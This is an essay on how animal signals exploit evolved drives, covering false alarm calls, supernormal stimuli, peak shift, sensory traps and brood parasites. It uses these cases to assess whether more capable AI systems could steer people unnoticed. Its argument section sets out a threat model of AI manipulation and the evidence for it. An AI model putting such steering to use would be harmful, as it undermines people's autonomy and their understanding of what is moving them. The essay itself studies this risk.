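# Steering people through evolved drives: what animal exploitation suggests about persuasion by smarter systems

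## What does it mean to steer someone through an evolved drive?

White-winged shrikes forage in flocks with other bird species, and when a shrike sees a predator, it gives an alarm call that sends the flock diving for cover. According to Billings and Blumstein (2019), in *Communication*, shrikes also give the call when there is no predator and then feed without competition while the other birds hide.

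The other birds lose food because the call acts on a drive. A drive is a motivation shaped by evolution, such as hunger, fear, attachment or the wish for status, that makes an organism pursue or avoid certain cues. A cue is a perceptible feature that indicated something valuable in the environment where the response evolved. Sweetness indicated energy in ripe fruit, and an alarm call gave timely warning of a hawk. The flock is the receiver, the party that responds to a signal, and the shrike is the exploiter, the party that gains from producing the signal at the receiver's expense. Steering someone through an evolved drive means producing the cue without the thing it used to indicate, as the shrike does, so that the receiver's own motivation leads it to act for the exploiter's benefit.

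Biologists often use "cue" more narrowly, for a feature that is informative but, unlike a signal, did not evolve because it communicates. In Billings and Blumstein's example, an owl that hunts by watching the grass move is using a cue, because the mouse does not move the grass to tell the owl anything. The distinction matters little for steering, since the receiver responds to the feature either way, so "cue" can cover both.

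Receivers can be steered this way because no animal can directly perceive what is good for its survival and reproduction. It responds instead to features that accompanied those things in past environments but may not accompany them now. For example, a factory can make sweet food without fruit, and a cuckoo chick can get food from birds that are not its parents.

Steering someone through an evolved drive doesn't require an intent to deceive. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, Searcy and Nowicki (2005) count a case as deception when a receiver registers something Y from a signaler and responds in a way that benefits the signaler and would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is not the case. This definition doesn't include intentions or beliefs. They point out that a false alarm should have the same benefits and harms whether or not the caller can form an intention. The same holds for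 a ranking algorithm that has no model of why a video keeps people watching.

Searcy and Nowicki argue that the other birds keep falling for the false alarms because a signal only has to be "honest on average", meaning that the receiver does better by attending to it than by ignoring it. That condition can be very weak. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a bird loses one unit of food whenever it dives for cover, and the equivalent of a hundred units if it stays put when a hawk is really there. Then it does better to obey every call as long as more than one call in a hundred is true. The shrikes could lie 98 times out of 100 and the flock would still be right to dive. A receiver can therefore be well adapted and heavily exploited at the same time, if ignoring a true signal is harmful enough.

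### Signals as a contest

In 1964 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen wrote that the receiver of a signal responds "in such a way that the welfare of the species is promoted". Richard Dawkins and John Krebs attacked this view in their 1978 paper *Animal signals: information or manipulation?* They argued that natural selection favors behavior that helps the individual who performs it, so cooperation needs a special explanation. They proposed treating a signal as an attempt to make the receiver do something that benefits the signaler, and suggested dropping the notion of information. Robert Hinde, another ethologist, replied in 1981 that they had built a "straw man" out of unrepresentative quotations. Searcy and Nowicki partly agree with Hinde about Tinbergen, but they think the cooperative view did not survive the criticism, whoever had held it.

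Dawkins and Krebs gave receivers no active role in their 1978 paper, which left a problem. If signals carry nothing useful to receivers, receivers should evolve to ignore them, and signaling should then stop. Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, gave receivers a role by describing a contest between a manipulator, which alters the behavior of others to its own advantage, and a "mind-reader", which anticipates what others will do. Mind-reading here means only prediction from outward signs, as when a dog treats another dog's bared teeth as a sign of a coming bite. The two roles reinforce each other. Skill at reading such signs also exposes an animal to manipulation, because another animal can now influence it by baring its teeth, whether or not a bite is coming.

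Beecher (2021), in *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, stresses that receivers also influence signalers, by showing "sales resistance" and even by setting conditions. A female frog that approaches only calling males forces males to call, though the calls also attract bats. Over many generations, this pressure from both sides tends to produce mostly reliable signals.

A small model makes the logic exact. In Jason Noble's *Co-operative and competitive signalling*, a signaler knows whether food is present and may send a signal at cost $C_S$. The receiver sees only the signal and may respond at cost $C_R$. If there is food and the receiver responds, the signaler gets $P_S$ and the receiver gets $P_R$. Signaling only when there is food, and responding only to the signal, is a stable arrangement when

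$$P_S > C_S > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P_R > C_R > 0.$$

Both sides have to come out ahead. When their interests conflict, the game has no stable communication at all.

This result is less reassuring for receivers than it looks, because the model leaves out the shrike. The model's signaler is unaffected by what the receiver does when there is no food, so it has no motive to send a false signal. The result also describes a population whose receivers have had many generations to stop responding, while people who meet a new kind of signal are at the start of that process. They can learn, warn each other and, unlike birds, pass laws, but they will not evolve a defense against a product that changes every few weeks.

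### Persuasion and manipulation

Steering people is more complicated because people also influence each other by giving reasons, which the listener can inspect and reject. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse the beliefs they come to hold.

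Bengio and colleagues add that researchers disagree about where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) shows why this is hard to settle. One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would fit, if it worked as people imagine, but almost nothing in ordinary life does. Someone who exaggerates, flatters or plays on a friend's fears leaves the friend able to deliberate. Another proposal is that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily notice. But nagging and guilt trips are obvious, and people still call them manipulative. A third account treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to get people to violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential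 account and rejects it.

Nudges are small changes in how a choice is presented that push people toward a supposedly better option. A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and more patients probably agree to the operation when they hear the first version. Both statements are true, and the surgeon has to say one of them first. Philosophers don't agree on which nudges are manipulative.

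Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be intentional. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats manipulation and persuasion as overlapping, and says that manipulation is often covert. The word "deliberately" is a poor fit for a system that has only learned which outputs keep people talking. Bengio and colleagues accept that manipulative effects can be unintended. The shrikes give us a reason to agree, since the flock loses its food whether or not the shrike means to deceive it.

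Steering someone through a drive is not always manipulation. Someone who smells fresh bread, feels hungry and buys a loaf understands what happened well enough. A baker who pumps an artificial bread smell into the street is a harder case, because the customer knows they are hungry but doesn't know about the pump. An experiment therefore has to measure separately whether the cue influenced the customer and whether the customer understood what was going on.

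### Wanting and liking

People may keep coming back to something even if it does them no good. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson gave a reason to think so. They argued that what psychologists had lumped together as "reward" has two parts, wanting (the pull toward a reward) and liking (the pleasure it gives), which depend on partly different processes in the brain.

Cindy Wyvell and Berridge tested the idea in rats in 2000. The rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets, and in separate sessions they learned that a light meant free pellets. The researchers then injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, and switched on the light while the lever delivered nothing. The light made rats press more even without the drug, and the drug greatly increased this effect. But the drug did not make the sugar more pleasant.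 When the researchers gave the rats sugar solution, the drugged animals showed no more of the mouth movements that rats make when something tastes good.

The rat experiment shows that wanting and liking can separate, but it relied on an injection into the brain and does not show that a phone app or any other product separates them in people. Still, the possibility makes hours of use or number of visits a poor measure of benefit, because those figures reflect wanting. To find out whether an exploiter has worked against someone's interests, a researcher needs another measure, such as how people feel afterwards or whether they would choose the same thing again after thinking about it.

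### The argument

The worry about more capable systems can now be set out in steps.

1. Responses follow cues, and not directly the benefits that the cues used to indicate.
2. An exploiter can exaggerate a cue or fake it.
3. People have responses of this kind.
4. A system that can test signals on people and adjust them will find the ones that work.
5. People often will not notice what is moving them.
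6. So a more capable system could steer people far, unseen.

Fairly simple experiments can test whether responses follow cues (premise 1). The experimenter presents the cue without the benefit and records whether the animal responds and for how long. If the animal soon learns that the cue is empty, that counts against the premise, because an exploiter would get only a few responses. Guilford and Marian Dawkins, in *Receiver psychology and the design of animal signals*, give a different sort of support with cases where a property that the receiver's brain already had helps to explain why a signal looks or sounds the way it does.

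By exaggerating a cue (premise 2), an exploiter can get a stronger response than the real thing does, but only if the response keeps growing as the cue goes beyond anything in nature. Biologists call such exaggerated cues supernormal stimuli. If the response peaks at the cue's natural value, the exploiter can at best match the real thing by copying it.

To show that people have such responses (premise 3), studies have to change the cue while holding the benefit fixed. *Humans are not fooled by size illusions in attractiveness judgements* reports evidence against the premise. It tested size contrast, which makes an object look bigger next to small ones, and found that whether people saw the illusion depended on the kind of judgment they were making. The illusion did not fool them when they judged attractiveness. The paper argues that receivers who can suppress an illusion when choosing a mate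 would have left more offspring, so there is no reason to expect a permanent weakness there. This result covers only one family of illusions and one kind of choice, but it suggests that the argument relying on premise 3 could fail more generally, because people may be easiest to fool in laboratory tasks where little depends on the answer.

Researchers can test whether a system will find the signals that work (premise 4) by randomly assigning people to signals the system has optimized or to ones it has not. The early results on language models are mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that training a model on whether it convinced people makes it more persuasive, while tailoring messages to the individual adds about 3 percentage points in some studies and close to nothing in others. The outcome the system is optimized for also matters. A system that learns from clicks will find signals that get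 clicks, which may or may not also affect spending, votes or friendships.

Noticing (premise 5) is hard to define because people may know they are talking to an AI but miss that it is steering them, or notice the steering but underestimate its effect. The best evidence comes from comparing what people say influenced them with what the experimenter varied. Testing the effect of warnings also helps. If accurately warned people respond just as strongly as unwarned people, the premise matters less than it seems to, because noticing would not have protected them.

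Every premise could be true and the conclusion (6) still false, because "far" is a claim about size and the total effect could be small. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which each tenfold increase in training compute made models about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive. At that rate, three more tenfold increases would add between 5 and 6 points, which could swing a close election but would hardly amount to control over anyone. That study measured persuasion on policy issues, though, and the influence of a chatbot that works on someone's loneliness over several months might grow at a quite different rate. Outside the laboratory, reaching people costs money, their mistakes have worse consequences, and they hear from other sources. The conclusion would gain support from lasting effects on real, high-stakes decisions if those effects grew as systems became more capable and people failed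 to detect them. It would lose support if effects outside the laboratory stayed small while the systems improved. The answer could also differ from drive to drive, with strong effects on attachment, say, and hardly any on how people spend their savings.

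## Why do animals prefer an exaggerated cue to the real thing?

A hungry herring gull chick pecks at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot near the tip, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that chicks pecked even more at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near its end, though no gull has a bill like that. The rod became the standard example of a supernormal stimulus, the kind of evidence premise 2 depends on. How much an exploiter could gain depends on how much stronger the response gets and how long it lasts, and the classic experiments give incomplete evidence on both.

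### What gull chicks peck at

Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard gull heads and counted the pecks. Hailman used the same method in a North Carolina colony in 1959, and *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* gives the count for every chick. Hailman took chicks from their nests, moved each model slightly in front of them for one minute, and randomized the order because chicks lose interest as a session goes on.

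Ten chicks pecked on average 19.2 times a minute at a flat, painted profile of an adult's head, 7.1 times at a bill with no head, and 1.1 times at a head with no bill, though one chick pecked the full profile 45 times and another only 5. So the bill was the cue. When Hailman added imitation food to the bill in a later series, to resemble the actual benefit, the chicks pecked less and often tried to hide, but the "food" was white and may simply have looked strange.

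In another series, nine laughing gull chicks pecked 26.8 times a minute at a normal bill and 20.7 times at an extremely long, thin one, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Tinbergen and Perdeck had found that herring gull chicks preferred the long, thin bill, but black-headed gull chicks, like laughing gulls, pecked it no more than a normal one. The same exaggeration seems to work on one gull species and not on its close relatives, though Hailman warned that the studies used different techniques and chicks of different ages.

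It is also unclear why the striped rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching under its parent first sees the bill from below, where the bill looks narrow and the spot looks like a long red streak. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested this by showing the rod and card models of a head in profile and from below to 31 chicks that had hatched in an incubator and were about a day old. The experiment gave little support to Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation, which also doesn't account for the white stripes or for the supernormal pecking that other experiments have found in some gulls whose adults have no red spot.

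Ross-Smith found somewhat more support for the idea that the rod looks like food. Worms, insect larvae and small fish can be thin, reddish and striped, and the chicks chose food that shared these features with the rod. In a 1981 experiment, gull chicks peeped at models of heads but stayed fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously, which suggests that they did not take the rods for parents. But Ross-Smith could not rule out a third possibility, that the preference is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works.

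If the food explanation is right, the rod may be a decent imitation of a worm that chicks prefer to a bill. It would not be an exaggerated bill. Calling a stimulus supernormal assumes that we know which natural cue the animal is comparing it with, and we don't know that for the rod, the most famous example.

### How the red spot became a textbook fact

The best-known result from these experiments is that chicks prefer a red spot. Tinbergen's first data didn't show that the red dot is "the critical component" that releases pecking, although Macmillan's *Releasing a Fixed Action Pattern*, a textbook figure, credits him with showing this.

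In 1947, Tinbergen showed wild chicks model heads with a red, black, blue, white or yellow spot. The chicks pecked more at the black spot than at the red one. The dominant view in animal behavior at the time was that learning was all-important, but Tinbergen argued that animals are born with instincts suited to their environment. This account comes from a 2009 *Nature* news article by John Whitfield, which Talpa reproduced on a photography site in *The red spot*.

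In a 1949 paper, Tinbergen attributed this to a flaw in the experimental design. The red-spotted model had appeared much more often than the others, so the chicks might have habituated to it, meaning they stopped responding after seeing it so many times. He then compared only red and black, showing them equally often, and the chicks preferred red. From this result he calculated a correction factor and applied it to the original counts, which reduced the apparent preference for the other colors. He was open about the correction at first, but *The Study of Instinct* (1951) and *The Herring Gull's World* (1953) omitted it, so the adjusted numbers looked like raw data.

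In *Zilvermeeuwennieuws*, a Dutch article written after the 1953 book, Tinbergen cited the original 1948 report for the claim that newly hatched chicks tend to peck at all red objects. *Nature* quoted Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden University, as saying that between the first account and the last "a lot of small steps make a big one".

Ten Cate could trace those steps because Tinbergen had left the data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. Machteld, a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, recalls, but is not certain, that they turned up in an old set of drawers that had ended up in his office. Students on ten Cate's course then suggested repeating the experiment.

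*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports two experiments with replicas of the original models. The first followed the original design, showing the red-spotted model more often than the others, and red again did not come first. The second showed every model equally often, which Tinbergen had never done with the full set. This time the chicks preferred red, and the other models kept the same order as before. The data also supported Tinbergen's explanation, because the chicks' interest in the red-spotted model had fallen disproportionately when they saw it more often.

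So Tinbergen was right about the preference and had a reasonable explanation for the odd result, but he later wrote as if the evidence had been clean from the start. *Taking science on faith* (2009), a blog comment on the affair, counts ten publications that retold the experiment and accuses Tinbergen of "explaining away results he didn't like". The accusation seems fair for the books, but less so for the 1949 paper, where he stated the problem and tried to test his explanation.

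The preference for red holds up when the experimenter shows the colors equally often, but the claim that the red spot is the one critical component does not. Laughing gull chicks beg vigorously from a bill that has no spot, and contrast matters as well as color in some related birds. Cullen (1964) found in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* that tern chicks pecked less at a plain red bill, the natural color in the breeding season, than at one with a black tip, which is how the bill looks in winter.

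The chicks' habituation may be the most useful finding for understanding exploitation. The most attractive color lost its lead simply because the chicks saw it too often. Ross-Smith also found that inexperienced chicks pecked at a wide range of things and then adjusted quickly with experience. Both findings count against a strong version of premise 1, because an exploiter who relied on one fixed cue would see the response fade.

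The color experiments also have little to do with exaggeration, because red is the natural color. Spot size is more relevant. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that chicks pecked more at a dummy head when its spot was larger. But all the sizes were within the range found in real gulls, so the result doesn't show how chicks would respond to spots outside that range.

### Eggs, butterflies and beer bottles

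Eggs are a clearer case. A gull that finds an egg outside its nest rolls it back in with its bill, so an experimenter can put two objects near the nest and see which one the bird takes. When Tinbergen offered a nesting gull a model much bigger than its own egg, the gull rolled it in. The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends and colleagues later placed pairs of dummy eggs on the nest rim. In one set of tests, herring gulls consistently preferred the lighter of two grays, but did not reliably prefer pure white to darker shades. In a study published in 1937, ringed plovers, which lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles, preferred white dummies with black speckles.

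A few crude visual features are enough to make a male butterfly chase a female. Tinbergen found that male grayling butterflies pursued darker dummy females more often. Male silver-washed fritillaries respond to the flicker of a female's orange wings. In experiments published in 1958, the German zoologist Dietrich Magnus replaced the female with a rotating drum that flickered between orange and dark. Males preferred flicker much faster than any real butterfly's wingbeat, up to about the rate at which their eyes could no longer resolve it.

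The jewel beetle example is more famous, but the evidence for it is thinner. Near Dongara in Western Australia, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz noticed a male jewel beetle trying to mate with a discarded beer bottle, which was squat and brown. According to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), a radio station's account that quotes their 1983 paper, they found three more of these bottles nearby, two of them with males on top. They then laid four bottles on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted them in all. The beetles "did not leave unless displaced by us", and one held on while ants bit its genitals.

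*This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences* (Van Den Berg, 2021), a short piece in *National Geographic*, shows four beetles on a bottle at Shark Bay, farther up the coast, so the behavior was not limited to one roadside. Gwynne and Rentz's test shows that a bottle is enough to attract a male, and that he may stay on it even when this does him great harm. But the test did not offer males a choice between a bottle and a female, so it doesn't show that they prefer the bottle, which is what "supernormal" would mean.

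### Peak shift

Psychologists found a related effect by training animals on stimuli that meant nothing to them beforehand. A pigeon that gets food for pecking at a 550-nanometer light, which is yellowish green, also pecks at lights of similar colors, but pecks less the further their wavelengths are from 550. The graph of pecks against wavelength, called a generalization gradient, is a hump that peaks at 550.

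In 1959, H. M. Hanson fed pigeons for pecking at a 550-nanometer light but not for pecking at a light of a longer wavelength. When Hanson then tested them on a range of lights, they pecked most at one with a wavelength shorter than 550 nanometers, farther from the unrewarded light, even though pecking at it had never earned them food. This effect is called peak shift, and it was larger when the two training lights were closer in wavelength.

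Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937, which Clark Hull developed. On this account, the rewarded stimulus leaves behind a hump of attraction and the unrewarded stimulus leaves behind a hump of inhibition. The animal's response to anything new is the attraction minus the inhibition. Suppose that the rewarded stimulus is at 0 on some scale, the unrewarded one is at −1, and inhibition is half as strong as attraction:

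$$r(x) = e^{-x^2/2} - 0.5\,e^{-(x+1)^2/2}$$

| Stimulus $x$ | Attraction | Inhibition | Response $r(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.29 (peak) | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The peak moves because the attraction curve is flat at its top while the inhibition curve is still falling there. A small step to the right of 0 costs almost no attraction and gets rid of some inhibition. To find the peak exactly, set the derivative to zero, which gives

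$$x = 0.5\,(x+1)\,e^{-(x+1/2)},$$

and the solution is about 0.29. If the unrewarded stimulus sits at −2 instead, the peak falls at about 0.11, and with the unrewarded stimulus at −3 it falls at about 0.02. That fits Hanson's finding that the shift shrinks as the two training stimuli move apart.

Even an exploiter who knew this animal perfectly could raise its response by only about 6%, from 0.70 to 0.74, and any exaggeration beyond about 0.6 does worse than the rewarded stimulus. The peak is still below 1, which is how strongly an animal that had never met the unrewarded stimulus would respond to the rewarded one. The 6% depends on made-up widths and strengths for the two curves, but real peak shifts can be small too. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, Strang and Muth (2023) trained bumblebees to visit artificial flowers of one color and avoid another,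 then offered them six colors with no reward. The bees visited a new color, further from the avoided color than the rewarded one was, about as often as the rewarded color. This weak shift was even smaller in other bees that were given an unexpected drink of sugar water just before the test.

Peak shift also happens outside training boxes. Young zebra finches learn from their parents' appearance how to tell the sexes apart, and males grow up to prefer a beak color that differs from their father's even more than their mother's does. The effect is harder to find in people. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (Lee and Livesey, 2018) explains that this is because people tend to work out a rule such as "the darker one" and apply it most confidently to the extremes.

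### Responses that keep growing

The worked example cannot explain the fritillary's response. Both of its curves are bell-shaped, so the predicted response always falls back toward zero once the stimulus is far enough from the training values. The example also applies only to animals that have encountered an unrewarded stimulus, which a chick straight out of an incubator has not.

Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, offer a model that handles both problems. They describe a stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor cell in the sense organ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between two stimuli $a$ and $b$ is what you get by multiplying their activations cell by cell and adding up the results:

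$$a\cdot b = \sum_i a_i b_i$$

If $s^+$ is the stimulus the animal responds to and $s^-$ the one it ignores, a new stimulus $s$ should draw a stronger response the larger the difference

$$d(s) = s\cdot s^+ - s\cdot s^-.$$

In an eye with just two receptors, a rewarded light might activate each receptor at 0.5 and a dimmer, unrewarded light might activate each at 0.3. For the rewarded light, $d$ is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. For a new, brighter light that activates each receptor at 0.8, $d$ is 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32. Although the brighter light differs from the rewarded light, it overlaps with the rewarded light more than the rewarded light overlaps with itself, because it drives the same receptors harder. These numbers do not mean that the animal will respond 60% more to the brighter light, because $d$ only ranks stimuli.

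Ghirlanda and Enquist show that this holds generally along the straight line from $s^-$ through $s^+$. Write a stimulus on that line as $s(x) = x\,s^+ + (1-x)\,s^-$, so that $x = 0$ is the ignored stimulus and $x = 1$ the effective one. Then

$$d(s(x)) = \lVert s^+ - s^-\rVert^2\,x + \text{constant}.$$

The squared distance that multiplies $x$ is always positive, so the predicted response keeps rising past $x = 1$ until the receptors reach their limit. Changing the brightness of a light or the loudness of a sound moves the stimulus along such a line, but changing the wavelength does not, because it raises activity in some receptors and lowers it in others while the total stays about the same. Past a certain point, the receptor activity produced by the new color overlaps less with that produced by the rewarded one, so the model reproduces the hump and the modest shift that Hanson saw.

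In this model, an exaggerated cue can be less intense than the real thing. In an experiment that Ghirlanda and Enquist cite, one group of rats learned to respond to a noise of 87 decibels and ignore one of 78, and another group learned the reverse. In both groups, the response rose in the direction from the ignored noise to the rewarded one, so the second group responded more as the noise got quieter. The graylings' preference for darker females would fit the same pattern.

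Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that evolution can shape an animal's responses as training does. A plover whose ancestors retrieved eggs and ignored the sand and gravel around the nest should respond most to objects that differ from that background in the same way eggs do, but to a greater degree. An egg with black speckles on white fits that description. Ghirlanda and Enquist call this explanation provisional because the 1937 study tested no other dummies. A proper test would use a wider range of eggs, including one with light speckles on a dark background, which should draw a weaker response than a plain egg.

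*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003), a later review of experiments on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, found the same division. When a change only rearranged a constant amount of stimulation, the strongest response was not much stronger than the response to familiar stimuli. When the change made the stimulation more or less intense, some new stimuli drew considerably stronger responses. Learned and inherited responses followed much the same pattern, and the review found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. The difference between the small bias in Hanson's pigeons and the large one in the egg experiments therefore seems to depend more on the kind of feature the experimenter exaggerated than on whether the bias was learned or inherited.

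Biologists call a preference open-ended if it doesn't decline as the cue becomes more exaggerated. *Endless forms of sexual selection* (Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) adds the qualification "within the interval considered", which matters because a preference can look open-ended if the experimenter stopped too soon. The gulls' preference for lighter eggs stopped at white, and a fritillary can't prefer a flicker too fast for its eyes to resolve.

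### Why natural selection leaves the response in place

Selection can only act on mistakes that animals actually make. A gull that neglects its own egg for a giant dummy would leave fewer offspring, but its ancestors never encountered giant eggs, so selection had no opportunity to limit the response. Similarly, a male stickleback will attack all sorts of red objects, which is safe enough in a pond, where a red thing that enters his territory is almost always a rival.

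This explains why nothing stops the response from growing, but not why it grows. If selection had no effect outside the natural range, the response there could just as well fall, or vary at random between species. The overlap model explains the rise by deriving it from how receptors work. Both explanations are needed, because a response that the senses push upward will stay that way only if it never put the animal's ancestors at a disadvantage.

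Together they also suggest that the effects should be strongest when the feature can increase in intensity and the animal's ancestors rarely met harmful things that had too much of it. Where such things were common, selection should already have made the animal cautious.

Gwynne and Rentz's beetles no longer meet the second condition, because their habitat now contains bottles, and a male that spends the day on one, or dies there, is not fathering offspring. If males differ genetically in how readily they mount brown glass, those that mount it less readily should become more common over many generations.

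## How do other species exploit these responses, and what limits them?

Some animals gain from producing misleading cues, and natural selection keeps the versions that work, much as a company keeps the version of a web page that sells more. Beer bottles don't become more attractive to beetles in this way, because a bottle gains nothing when a beetle mounts it. Deceptive animals are therefore a better guide than bottles or cardboard gulls to what an adapting exploiter can achieve and what stops it.

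Such a signal can start in two main ways. In sensory exploitation, it takes advantage of a bias the receiver already had, such as an ear especially sensitive to certain pitches. In a sensory trap, it copies a cue that the receiver follows for another purpose, such as finding food or shelter. The receiver does not necessarily lose in either case. Many of the best-studied cases involve males attracting females of their own species, and the two share an interest in producing young, which a spider and a moth do not.

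### A bias in a frog's ear

Male túngara frogs call at night to attract females. Each call has a whine that falls from about 900 to 400 hertz in less than half a second. The male can add up to six chucks, which are much shorter and contain many higher frequencies. Michael Ryan told Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990*, that when he started working on frogs, the accepted view was that calls evolved to identify the caller's species. That view is mostly right, but it doesn't explain the chuck, because a female can recognize a male of her species from the whine alone.

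In 1990 Ryan and Stanley Rand reported that female frogs given a choice between two loudspeakers preferred calls with chucks. The proposed explanation is that a call with both a whine and a chuck excites more of the frog's inner ear. The whine mainly stimulates the organ for low frequencies, and the chuck stimulates a separate organ for high ones.

This counts as sensory exploitation only if the bias is older than the chuck. Ryan and Rand therefore tested females of a related species whose males never chuck. They added three túngara chucks to these males' calls, and the females preferred the altered calls. This suggested that the common ancestor of the two species already had the preference, and that the first túngara males to chuck exploited it.

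*The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs* (Ron, 2008) challenged this history. Ron tested females of three species whose males don't add chucks, including the species Ryan and Rand had used. Each female sat between two speakers, one playing a call of her own species and the other the same call with a chuck added. When Ron combined the results with earlier data on other species, only about a quarter of the species and populations showed a preference for chucks. On the reconstructed family tree, the chuck and the preference for it had appeared together several times, as we would expect if they had evolved together. Calls that stimulated the ear more were also not always more attractive. Tarano and Ryan (2002) had already found no preference for added calls of this kind in a more distant relative.

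Ron had preference data for only half the species in the group, so the inferred history could change again. But the most cited example of sensory exploitation is now disputed. Túngara females prefer chucks, and the dispute is over whether they did before any male made the call.

The females also limit how much males can gain from the preference. UT Austin's *Females can place limits on evolution of attractive features in males* (2011) describes experiments in which females became worse at telling calls apart as the calls grew more elaborate. This would happen if they judged differences as proportions, because going from one chuck to two doubles the number, while going from five to six adds only 20%. Exaggeration can therefore stop helping males even if the females' response doesn't weaken, because the extra effort no longer makes a noticeable difference.

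### Hiding places that attract mates

Fiddler crabs live in burrows on mudflats and beaches. Males of one species, *Uca beebei*, sometimes build a mud pillar beside the burrow, and males of another, *Uca musica*, build a hood of sand. Females looking for a mate have to cross open ground, where predators can catch them. In 1995 John Christy, a biologist at the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute, argued that the structures work as sensory traps. A crab away from its burrow tends to run to upright objects and hide beside them, so a male who builds one attracts females looking for cover.

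Females make many of these dangerous trips. According to Christy, Baum and Backwell (2003), in *Attractiveness of sand hoods built by courting male fiddler crabs, Uca musica*, a female visits an average of 17 males in 17 minutes before she chooses one, and she prefers to visit males with hoods. That preference could mean that hoods indicate good mates. *Interspecific attractiveness of structures built by courting male* describes an experiment that tested this explanation against Christy's, using females of both building species and of a third species whose males build nothing. The researchers added hoods and pillars to a ring of empty burrows with no males present, then released each female in the center. The preference for structures was not limited to the species that build them, as Christy's explanation predicts.

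If the structures appeal to fear, they should work better on frightened crabs. *The attractiveness of courtship signals increases with predation risk*, by Kim, Christy and Choe, reports that they do. The strength of a response therefore depends on the receiver's state as well as the cue, so an exploiter can gain by choosing when to signal, without changing the signal.

The female crab may not lose anything, since she gets cover and a mate. Other traps look more one-sided. *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* (Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues, 2024) mentions male lyrebirds that keep females from leaving during courtship by imitating alarm calls, and male fish of one species that attract hungry females with ornaments that look like ants.

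### False mates and false chicks

A bolas spider catches moths at night with a drop of glue on the end of a thread. Rubin and Kawahara (2023), in *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*, note that the spiders attract their prey by imitating the pheromones of female moths. The chemical evidence dates from 1987, when Mark Stowe and colleagues collected vapors from hunting spiders and found compounds that female moths use to attract males. The spider doesn't need to exaggerate the scent. A male moth that ignored it would have trouble finding a mate, so, as with the shrikes' alarm call, the receiver usually does better by responding.

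Brood parasites, which leave their eggs for other birds to raise, need their hosts' response to last for weeks. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how a female common cuckoo removes one egg from the host's nest and lays her own in under ten seconds. The cuckoo chick usually hatches first and, while still naked and blind, pushes everything else out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, by which time it may be six times their weight.

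A young cuckoo needs more food than parent birds would normally bring a single chick. In 1998 Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested how it gets more. They replaced the brood in reed warbler nests with one blackbird chick, which, like a cuckoo, is much bigger than a warbler chick. Times Higher Education reported that the parents brought it only one chick's share. When the researchers played recorded cuckoo begging beside the nest, the parents brought enough for a whole brood. So the call, but not size alone, could explain the extra food. The rapid "si-si-si" of one cuckoo resembles several warbler chicks begging at once.

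The chick of the Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo of East Asia uses a visual version of the trick. It too is alone in the nest, and it has a patch of bare yellow skin on each wing that matches the inside of its mouth. *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging* (Tanaka and Ueda, 2005) proposed that the chick displays the patches to look like more than one open mouth. When the researchers painted the patches black, the chicks got less food, according to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*. The patches are not a very good likeness, but the nests are dark. *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition* (Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda, 2005) describes hosts mistaking a patch for a mouth.

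Both chicks seem to work by imitating a larger number of ordinary chicks rather than by being one extraordinary chick. Biologists once treated the cuckoo's bright red mouth as a supernormal stimulus. *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos* explains that this idea fell out of favor because experiments didn't support it, although those experiments didn't account for how birds see color.

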